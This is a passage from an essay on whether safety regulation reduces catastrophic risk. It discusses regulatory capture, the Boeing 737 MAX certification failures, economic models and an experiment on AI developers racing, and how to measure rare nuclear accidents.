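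The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn applied the same worry to AI in 2023, in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. 1a3orn uses invented scenes to illustrate patterns, not to make predictions. In one, a safety researcher called Alice suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests don't cover. Her manager orders her to work instead on a different problem, which is that the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. A fictional federal agency won't approve the model until that is fixed, although everyone involved knows that the regulations are out of date.

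In another scene, the agency refuses computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work, while approving large requests from leading AI companies and military contractors, whose paperwork fits its forms. In a third, licensing wipes out small open models and leaves a few companies with enormous power. In a fourth, a ban sends research abroad.

These are stories, so they can't show how often any of this happens, but they do identify a loss of safety work that wouldn't show up in a count of inspections or completed safety reports. If a company has 20 people who can investigate dangerous behaviour in a model and a rule makes eight of them do paperwork full-time, the company will look more compliant while doing 40% less investigation.

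Whether that happens depends on what the eight people would otherwise have done. The company might hire compliance staff and leave the researchers alone, though experienced researchers are scarce. Without a legal requirement, it might have employed fewer safety staff to begin with. Even in 1a3orn's scene, Alice has already had two months to investigate and has found nothing, and her manager's boss is losing patience. The company could easily have taken her off the problem without regulation.

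### Regulators with other priorities

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, which can happen without bribery. The Fraser Institute gives the usual explanation that a few producers each have a lot at stake in a regulator's decision, while millions of consumers each have very little, so only the producers get involved. The economist George Hilton wrote in 1972 that regulators rarely stay for a whole career. Someone who hopes to work in the industry later may find friends there more useful than a reputation for strictness.

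Peltzman proposed a more general model in 1976, in which regulators share out favours among competing groups to win as much political support as possible. Producers do well but don't get everything, because consumers and campaigners can organise too. Regulators in this model have an especially weak incentive to reduce catastrophic risk, because the people who would die in a future pandemic don't know who they are and can't organise until it is too late to prevent the deaths.

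Capture theory can also support regulating early. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes policymakers as racing against the rise of AI companies as an interest group. If companies gain political influence as they grow, a government that waits for better evidence will face a stronger lobby when it acts.

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, is more pessimistic about governments themselves. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after its current leaders have left office, so those leaders have little reason to prevent it, but strong reasons to build weapons before their rivals and to please organised groups at home. Tabarrok cites public debt and fossil fuel subsidies as signs that governments neglect future generations. The closest precedent is nuclear technology, where governments regulated civilian reactors strictly while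 racing one another to build nuclear weapons.

Campaigners may not overcome these incentives even if they get the law they want. In 1970, American environmentalists won a very powerful law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. According to Tabarrok, it now holds up solar and wind farms while exempting much oil and gas work. Something similar happened on a small scale when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the Senate in 2023. A senator quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that he may have meant the effect on jobs.

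David Mathers replied to Tabarrok's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that governments can restrict private AI companies and build military AI at the same time, or do neither, so the prospect of military AI is no reason to leave the companies unregulated. If military systems rely on commercial research, slowing the companies would slow the armed forces too. Another commenter, tlevin, argued that the essay shows only that governments regulate badly by default. To show that campaigning for a particular rule does harm, Tabarrok would have to explain why AI rules would turn out like the environmental law rather than the bans on CFCs and leaded petrol. Tabarrok answered that campaigns for good rules also spread fear, which other people use to promote bad ones.

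A commenter on LessWrong asked why anyone would entrust human survival to companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners often look further ahead than politicians, and that a retiring farmer, for example, won't exhaust the soil because that would lower the price of the farm. The argument works for soil because the buyer will pay for it, but the price of an AI company mostly leaves out harm to strangers, which is the kind of risk in dispute.

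Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted much of the criticism of government but still wanted rules because he thought an unregulated race would be worse. He favoured narrow measures that are hard to capture, such as making companies tell the public what their internal systems can do. Matthew Barnett, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at not much more than 10%, was warier of very strong controls, partly because they might lead to totalitarianism. People who think disaster is likely will be more willing to accept a clumsy regulator.

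One of Tabarrok's claims has also turned out to be wrong. Tabarrok wrote in the 2024 essay that no government would consider regulating misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue their own aims against human interests. California passed a law covering loss of control the following year, though its requirements are light, so governments may still do little about the problem.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

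Aviation is a hard test for theories of regulatory capture, because crashes are public, victims' families are easy to identify and investigators publish their findings. The 737 MAX updated a 1960s airliner with larger engines, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

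The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. Like aviation regulators in other countries, it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and detailed knowledge to do it all itself. It delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and eventually the approval of MCAS. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system, then made it considerably more powerful during flight testing. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers didn't know MCAS had become more powerful. A panel of American and foreign aviation officials, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

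The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of employees with this authority reported perceiving undue pressure.

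Lack of information does not fully explain the FAA's failures. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging on two other safety questions, one of which concerned the MAX. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the unmodified fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and grounded it only after the second crash, later than China and the European Union did. Both crashes happened abroad, which fits Tabarrok's point about harm beyond a government's borders, although American airlines were flying the same aircraft.

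Rules meant to ensure that pilots understood the aircraft gave Boeing a reason to play down the MCAS software. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and a significant new system might have led the FAA to require that training. Boeing asked the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

The FAA kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they detect a problem, and pilots now have to train in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA control over which company employees may act for it, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. Company employees could still do work on the FAA's behalf. An expert group ordered by Congress reported in 2024 that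 Boeing's reorganisation had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against employees who raised concerns. In January 2024 a fuselage panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. Nobody died. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and listed ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

Under the same delegated system, large American airlines had no passenger crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Regulation isn't the only reason for this record, but the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a regulator too close to its industry achieves nothing.

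### Compared with no rule

The economists described by the Fraser Institute reject what they call the "Nirvana approach", which condemns markets for falling short of an ideal that no real government could achieve either. By the same standard, their criticism of regulators has to compare regulation with a realistic alternative. Boeing misled the FAA, but that doesn't show that Boeing would have built a safer aircraft without the FAA.

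In the worked example, the rule cut total risk by 18%, with 80% of the covered activity complying and developers offsetting a quarter of the gain. If only 40% complied and developers offset half of the gain, the rule would still cut risk by 6%. Partial failures shrink the benefit, but it disappears only if at least one link in the chain fails completely. A 6% cut might not be worth its cost, and that could be a good reason to repeal the rule, but the rule would still make disaster less likely.

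To defend the stronger claim, critics need a case where offsetting cancels the rule's whole benefit, or where the rule makes something else worse. A rule might take researchers away from work the company would otherwise have done, or reassure people who would otherwise have checked for themselves. Foreign regulators and airlines relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the MAX, and if they would have tested MCAS properly without it, the approval did harm. The inquiries established that the approval was unreliable, but not that anyone else was ready to test the system better.

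## The case that the result depends on whom a rule binds and what it leaves free

People who hold the third view think that whether regulation makes disaster less likely depends on who has to obey it and which decisions it leaves free. A rule affects everyone who deals or competes with the party it binds, and the outcome depends on how they all react. The American car standards that Peltzman studied bound carmakers but left drivers free to choose their own speed. The Montreal Protocol limited CFC production in every member country, so a manufacturer that cut back did not lose its market to foreign rivals. They think differences like this in what rules cover explain much of the dispute between the other two views.

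The support for this view comes mostly from mathematical models of AI companies, along with one experiment. A model makes clear which assumptions its conclusion depends on, so readers can judge whether those assumptions fit the real industry, but it can't show how often something happens.

### A safety floor for one company in the chain

Most AI products involve at least two companies. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular job, such as summarising doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modelled what happens when a government sets a minimum safety standard for only one of these companies. They released their paper as a preprint in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in July 2026.

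The developer moves first and supplies an amount of safety, g. The specialist then adds more, bringing the finished product up to a level s. Customers pay r for each unit of safety, and the two companies share this revenue, with a fraction δ going to the developer. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

- developer's profit = δrs − c₀g²
- specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

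Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of safety, the companies split it equally, and both cost coefficients (c₀ and c₁) are 1. The developer's profit is then s − g², and the specialist's is s − (s − g)². Without a rule, each company adds 0.5 units of safety, the point at which a little more would cost as much as it earns. Final safety is therefore 1.0, and each company earns a profit of 0.75.

Suppose the government requires a safety level of 0.9 in the finished product, below the 1.0 the companies were already achieving, and makes the specialist alone responsible for reaching it. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 whatever the developer does. If the developer supplies nothing, it has no costs and still collects half the revenue, so its profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9. The specialist does all the work and makes 0.09, which is barely enough to keep it in the market. The rule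 therefore lowers the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.9.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.9 on the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Same, plus a floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floors of 1.2 on the specialist and 0.6 on the developer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

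A floor of 0.5 on the developer stops it from withdrawing its effort, and safety returns to 1.0. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the lopsided rule to a food law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of large suppliers. The suppliers could relax their checks, knowing that restaurants had to do a final inspection.

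With higher floors on both companies, safety rises to 1.2 and both make more money than they did without regulation. Each company would agree to do more if the other did too, because they share the extra revenue. But the specialist moves last, and once the developer has done its part, the specialist earns more by adding only 0.5. Without a law, the developer can't hold the specialist to the bargain. The researchers prove that some pair of floors like this exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. So companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation that also makes the product safer.

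The example fixes the revenue split, whereas in the paper the companies bargain over it. The researchers found that weak floors still backfired under several standard ways of modelling the bargain, even though a specialist facing a new legal duty could demand a larger share. They also proved that for any fixed split that gives both companies something, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue. In simulations of a fuller model where companies can also invest in performance, a developer with no floor of its own put its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist.

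In the example, a floor lowers safety only if it is between 0.75 and 1.0, a little below what companies were already doing. If the floor is below 0.75, the developer earns more by carrying on as before, and safety stays at 1.0. A floor above 1.0 raises safety even if it binds only the specialist, because the specialist can't cover the cost of meeting it alone, and the developer has to contribute something or lose the sale. With a floor of 1.2 on the specialist, the developer supplies about 0.1 and the product reaches 1.2.

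This makes the result less alarming for catastrophic risk than for ordinary product safety. The model assumes that customers pay for safety. Hospitals will pay for software that gets a patient's medication right, but they have much less reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers from a pandemic. If customers paid a tenth as much, the companies would supply a safety level of only 0.1 without a rule. Only floors between 0.075 and 0.1 would then backfire, and almost any serious requirement would be stricter than that.

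The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out, but Laufer notes that a real software company can't easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the underlying AI model. If only the developer can fix a dangerous ability, a rule that lets it do less safety work could cause more harm than the example suggests.

Laufer says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. California's SB 53 puts its duties on the developers of frontier models, so it is not the kind of rule that backfires in the model. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both developers and the companies that build applications.

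### A rule that leaves speed free

A rule can cover every company and still leave an important decision unrestricted. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing through takeoff, here the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, and serving customers. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a large commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI at any of the three developers destroys the value of them all.

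In the starting scenario, each developer spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. Takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan compares this race with a common rule, which binds all competitors at once so that none loses ground by following it. In the model, this rule sets the research share that would be best for the three developers together.

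| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race, 5% spent on safety | 50% | 75% |
| Race, 10% spent on safety | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| Race, 25% spent on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One developer nearly stops, others free | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 5.8% |

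In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety spending fivefold cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. Combining the same spending with a common rule on speed would lower that chance to 4.1%. The spending requirement achieves less on its own because developers respond to it by racing faster. When Gan made safety research more productive without changing how much developers spent on it, they also sped up, which cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit.

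A developer in a race feels a strong pull towards speed, and will accept a month's delay only if it removes far more danger than the common rule would require. Gan measures danger on a cumulative scale, on which a 75% chance of catastrophe counts as 139%. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.25%, which is just enough to make up for the wait. A racing developer needs it to remove 8.3%, for two reasons. First, two-thirds of the industry's loss from a developer's haste falls on its rivals. The developer ignores that part, which triples the 0.25% to 0.75%. Second, a developer that waits alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize, which adds the other 7.5%. A year's lead over two level rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. Requiring developers to spend more on safety leaves both reasons in place.

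The common rule that brings the risk down to 5.8%, however, almost halts capability research and stretches takeoff from 18 months to 69. A common rule that could delay takeoff by no more than a year would leave the risk at 47%, not much better than the 53.6% that developers reach by spending 25% on safety. Governments might find it easier to get agreement on safety spending than on a near-halt lasting years.

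Developers would probably also speed up less than the model predicts. In the model, they spend 25% of their computing power on safety and 75% on capability research, leaving none to serve customers. By the model's formula, giving up customers ends takeoff only about two months sooner. The developers do it because their payoffs don't include income from customers, but a real company has to cover its expenses.

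In the model, slowing down is useful only because safety research continues in the meantime. If safety researchers learned nothing, delay would mean living with dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. So a person who doubts that safety research is making progress has a reason to reject the argument for a common rule, whether or not they trust companies or governments.

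### If the danger is smaller

The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Many people would think it too high. Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, a cut of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing developer will accept a month's delay if it removes 1.7% of danger on the cumulative scale, still about seven times what the common rule requires.

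With the lower figure, the prize also explains less of the difference between the race and the common rule, 44% instead of 65%. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which Gan removes the prize and the harm to rivals. The rest of the difference comes from developers ignoring the harm they do to one another. This matters for choosing a remedy, because a policy that made developers pay for that harm would not address the prize.

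If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no amount of competitive pressure makes 50% research a stable choice for the three developers, so the scenario becomes inconsistent. Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but these aren't directly comparable because they also cover futures in which nobody goes through takeoff at full speed.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risk. The 18 months come from the same worked example, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing developers would choose 50% research. The model therefore shows what would follow if companies raced this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. It also assumes that each company picks one research share for the whole of takeoff and that losses to the public don't affect the choice of common rule.

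### One company slows down

AI companies often say that slowing down alone would let a rival take the lead. In Gan's model, if one developer cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two also slow a little, from 50% to 35%, rather than speeding up. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this fall is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Gan emphasises how far this falls short, but the developer that stops is only a third of the industry, so 27% is not much less than its share.

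How the other developers respond depends on the size of the prize. When three developers start level and one slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is more than three times what each developer would be worth without it, and speed up if it is less. Gan assumes the prize is exactly three times that value, so even a small change in this assumption would determine whether the others slow down or speed up.

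A different model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, is more encouraging about restraint. The University of Chicago's account of it, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, explains that if one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. A promise that the company can drop next month isn't convincing, and a law may be the easiest way to make it credible.

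In the same model, companies may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because they would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part. This would explain how an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. More companies make the race riskier. A limit on computing power can lower or raise the risk, because extra resources may let companies spend more on safety as well as on speed when there are only a few of them. A government that restricts chips to make AI safer would therefore first need to know something about the industry's structure.

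### The White House Accord

Gan applies the racing model to the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Turning it into law wouldn't change this, because companies required to accept audits could still choose how fast to go. In the model, the accord can at most raise safety spending or make it more productive, and developers would then offset part of the benefit.

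This is a fair criticism of the accord as a way to slow AI down, but the companies didn't sign it for that purpose. An auditor might also find a dangerous fault in a particular AI system and get it fixed before anyone uses the system. The model doesn't include auditors or faults in individual systems, and Gan acknowledges that it can't measure how well the monitoring works.

In the paper's model, complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every developer published each discovery immediately, nobody could get ahead, so nobody would gain by hurrying. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The model also considers only catastrophes caused by loss of control, so it leaves out people who might use published research to build weapons. Openness could easily increase that risk.

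### When companies slow down by themselves

The developers in Gan's model choose their speed only once. Real companies watch each other and can promise to go slowly as long as their rivals do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both companies' profits can happen at any time once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, but not before.

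The companies' behaviour depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how much they gain from it. In one of the paper's examples, safety knowledge advances half as fast as a company can develop AI at full speed, and a company's own progress raises its profits at twice the rate that its rival's progress lowers them. The danger of racing, expressed as a single disaster rate, then determines which outcomes are stable:

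| Disaster rate from racing | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race. No lasting agreement to keep pace with safety can hold. |
| Between 0.5 and 1.0 | Either racing or keeping pace with safety can be stable. |
| Above 1.0 | Keeping pace can be stable. Permanent racing can't. |

In the middle range, both companies prefer the slow outcome, but neither can reach it alone. With a disaster rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The loss is only about 1.5%, but enough to keep a profit-maximising company racing. A common rule might change behaviour here with very little enforcement, since each company wants to go slowly as long as the other does.

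Companies can cooperate more easily when safety research advances faster and when they are more patient. But even in the high-danger range, they may keep racing if AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge, because safety would take too long to catch up.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice for some time that an agreement has broken down. If releases lag internal use by six months and companies that keep the agreement advance at half of full speed, a company that breaks it can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. In the middle range, cooperation may survive a short lag but not a long one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

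A rule that only requires disclosure might therefore slow a race without setting a speed limit, which weakens Gan's verdict on the accord. But the accord's audits would slow a race only if competitors learned what the auditors found, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. When the danger is low, disclosure doesn't help, because the companies would race even if they had full information.

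"Low" here means low for the companies. A disaster costs them only their future profits, so a risk that would horrify the public may still be too small to make them slow down. This externality problem is the strongest reason to think voluntary restraint will fail in some of the cases where it matters most.

### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

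The player who was ahead at the end won a bonus of 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

From the second round onwards, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than those facing 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for differences such as nationality.

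The size of the prize helps explain why the threat of a setback had so little effect, since even a tiny lead wins all of it. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses the safe option. If the other does the same, they tie and each earns 59 points. A single unsafe choice is enough for the other to win outright. Even if the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, one unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% chance, so the expected payoff is about 99 points.

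People's choices were more closely related to what their opponents did. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This fits the idea that a company finds it harder to stay careful when its competitors are careless. It is the most useful result for deciding whom a rule should bind.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to the unsafe option, but this association was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and barely so. For players who had chosen unsafely in the previous round, the estimated association was in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, which makes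 a chance finding more likely, and they warn against treating the associations as causal.

The players also risked only their own money and couldn't hurt anyone else. The experiment included no regulator, so it can't show whether a common rule would have made them behave better. At most, it gives some reason to think that a rule binding both competitors would do more than a harsher penalty that leaves the race as it is.

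### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three views could accept everything in these models and still disagree, because the models leave several questions of fact open. One is whether anyone can measure a rule's effect on very rare disasters, for example by counting minor failures.

The views also differ on whether making companies pay for accidents makes them safer. It may not if the judgment-proof problem is severe, meaning that companies lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause, or if winning the race is worth more to a company than the damages it would owe.

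Work that a government restricts may stop, move abroad or continue in secret. A rule is common to all only if it reaches everyone who could do the dangerous work. Someone who expects the work mostly to stop has more reason to favour strict limits than someone who expects it to continue abroad or in secret.

The three views make different predictions about AI developers, who now have some experience with safety laws and pledges. If the first view is right, rules lead developers to take precautions they would otherwise have skipped. If the second is right, rules mostly produce documents. If the third is right, developers make real changes in whatever the rules cover but show little restraint in what the rules leave out, which so far includes the speed of development.

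## Whether an effect on rare disasters can be measured

Companies and regulators often cite years without a disaster as evidence that their precautions work. The "rule of three" is a quick way to check how much such a record proves. If something has had n chances to go wrong and never has, we can be 95% confident that its probability of going wrong each time is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the death rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a rate of 0.5%.

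The rule comes from finding the highest risk at which a record without disasters is still plausible. If the chance of disaster in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A country with 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident in any year, should expect about one such accident a century. Showing that the annual rate per reactor is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 300 years for this country. Now suppose that a new safety rule halves each reactor's chance of a severe accident.

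| Years observed | Chance of no accident without the rule | Chance of no accident with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 78% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% |

Although the rule works very well, the country has only a 22% chance of getting the 300 accident-free years it needs to show that the rate has fallen at all. If an accident happens during that time, the country will need more than 300 years of records. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, it would need about 1,900 years of records, even if it knew the original rate exactly.

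The real wait may be even longer. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) estimates that, with 388 reactors operating worldwide, there is a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. That is roughly one per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years, so a country with 100 reactors would need between 1,000 and 2,500 years without such an accident to show that its rate was lower. The calculation also assumes that reactors fail independently, which is doubtful because a single natural disaster can damage several at once.

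Drug regulators require the same calculation when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A drug company can recruit more patients, but nobody is going to build thousands of reactors to measure how often they melt down.

### Using what engineers already know

The rule of three doesn't take into account what people knew before they started counting. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that this is a serious mistake when the event hasn't happened yet. In one example, an injection used in medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new version has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new version, twelve times the known risk of the old one. A doctor who expected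 the two to be similar, and was 95% sure that the new one's risk was below 0.75%, would get an upper bound of 0.11%.

A government needn't wait 300 years before believing that a safety rule works, because it can also draw on what engineers know about reactors. But its confidence would come almost entirely from that knowledge. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the rule in the example halved the danger and that it did nothing. After 50 years without an accident, that person should put the chance that it worked at 56%. If there were one accident in that time, the figure should be 39%. Someone who started out 90% sure that the rule worked would be 92% sure after 50 years without an accident. Such a record should therefore persuade few critics of regulation, and few supporters should conclude that a rule has failed because it has no measurable benefit.

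Assuming the highest risk that the record allows isn't always the cautious choice either. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder was 5.3% based on the researchers' best estimate of the false-alarm rate, but only 1.8% based on the rule-of-three upper bound, because assuming more false alarms makes a positive result weaker evidence of disease. Similarly, a regulator who puts the upper bound on meltdown risk into a cost-benefit analysis will probably exaggerate the benefit of every rule that reduces it.

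### Counting minor failures

Meltdowns are too rare to count, so regulators and researchers usually count precursor events, which are minor failures used to gauge the chance of a major one. American plants must report safety problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its staff pick out the more worrying reports and calculate how likely each problem was to damage the reactor's core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically. The NRC put the chance of core damage at four in a million.

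The agency found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) concludes from the lack of any upward trend that the agency's oversight remains effective. The figures are not enough to show this, because two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total calculated risk. A rule that prevented half of the other 72 would nearly halve the count but cut the calculated risk by less than a fifth. Two such events in ten years are also far too few to reveal a trend.

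There are still good reasons to expect minor failures and disasters to rise and fall together. A meltdown usually requires several things to go wrong at once. A broken backup generator is harmless while the grid is working, but could be disastrous during a power cut. If a rule halves the share of time that generators are out of order, it also halves the chance of one being broken during a power cut. Bad management probably also causes both minor failures and disasters. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that incidents often reveal the conditions that lead to more serious accidents.

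However, some disasters have causes that rarely appear in a plant's incident record. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl began inside the plant, and human error made them worse, but Fukushima began with an earthquake at sea. Ramseyer writes in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* that massive earthquakes and tsunamis strike that coast every century. Better maintenance might have reduced minor incidents at Fukushima without raising its sea wall. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* also finds that nuclear accidents have become less frequent but more severe, so a fall in their number does not necessarily mean a fall in risk.

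A rule may also change how many events operators report without changing how many happen. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants had no effect on how carefully operators managed safety, but did make them follow the reporting rules more closely. Someone who looked only at the number of reports might have concluded that monitoring made the plants more dangerous. Reporting schemes for AI incidents could have the same problem.

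Penalties can distort the count in the other direction. Suppose a government fined operators for every emergency shutdown. Some would repair the faulty valves that cause shutdowns, and others might hesitate to shut down a reactor that needed it. Both responses would reduce the count, but the second would make a meltdown more likely, because emergency shutdowns are a safety measure. Since 1988 the NRC has left ordinary shutdowns, in which no safety equipment fails, out of its precursor figures because most carry little risk, but economists still use shutdowns as a main measure of reactor safety.

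### Reactors that changed owners

Around 2000, price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power on the open market. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others. In an invented example, unsafe events fall from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, so the extra drop of 0.2 is attributed to the sales. The method assumes that without the sales, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

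Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, with fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates were imprecise because such events are uncommon. Electricity output also rose sharply. One likely reason is that an owner that sells power at market prices loses a lot of money during a shutdown, while a regulated utility could pass most of its costs on to customers.

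These results don't show that safety regulation is unnecessary. The NRC regulated both groups throughout, so the study tested a change in ownership and prices, and Hausman thinks the improvement depended on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Hausman also says that the risk of catastrophe can't be measured directly, and presumes that it is correlated with the minor events. Meltdowns are too rare for the accident record to have shown whether the sales changed that risk. If the sales had doubled the yearly chance of a meltdown at each of 50 reactors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the expected number of extra meltdowns over ten years would have been 0.05.

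In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was consistently insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

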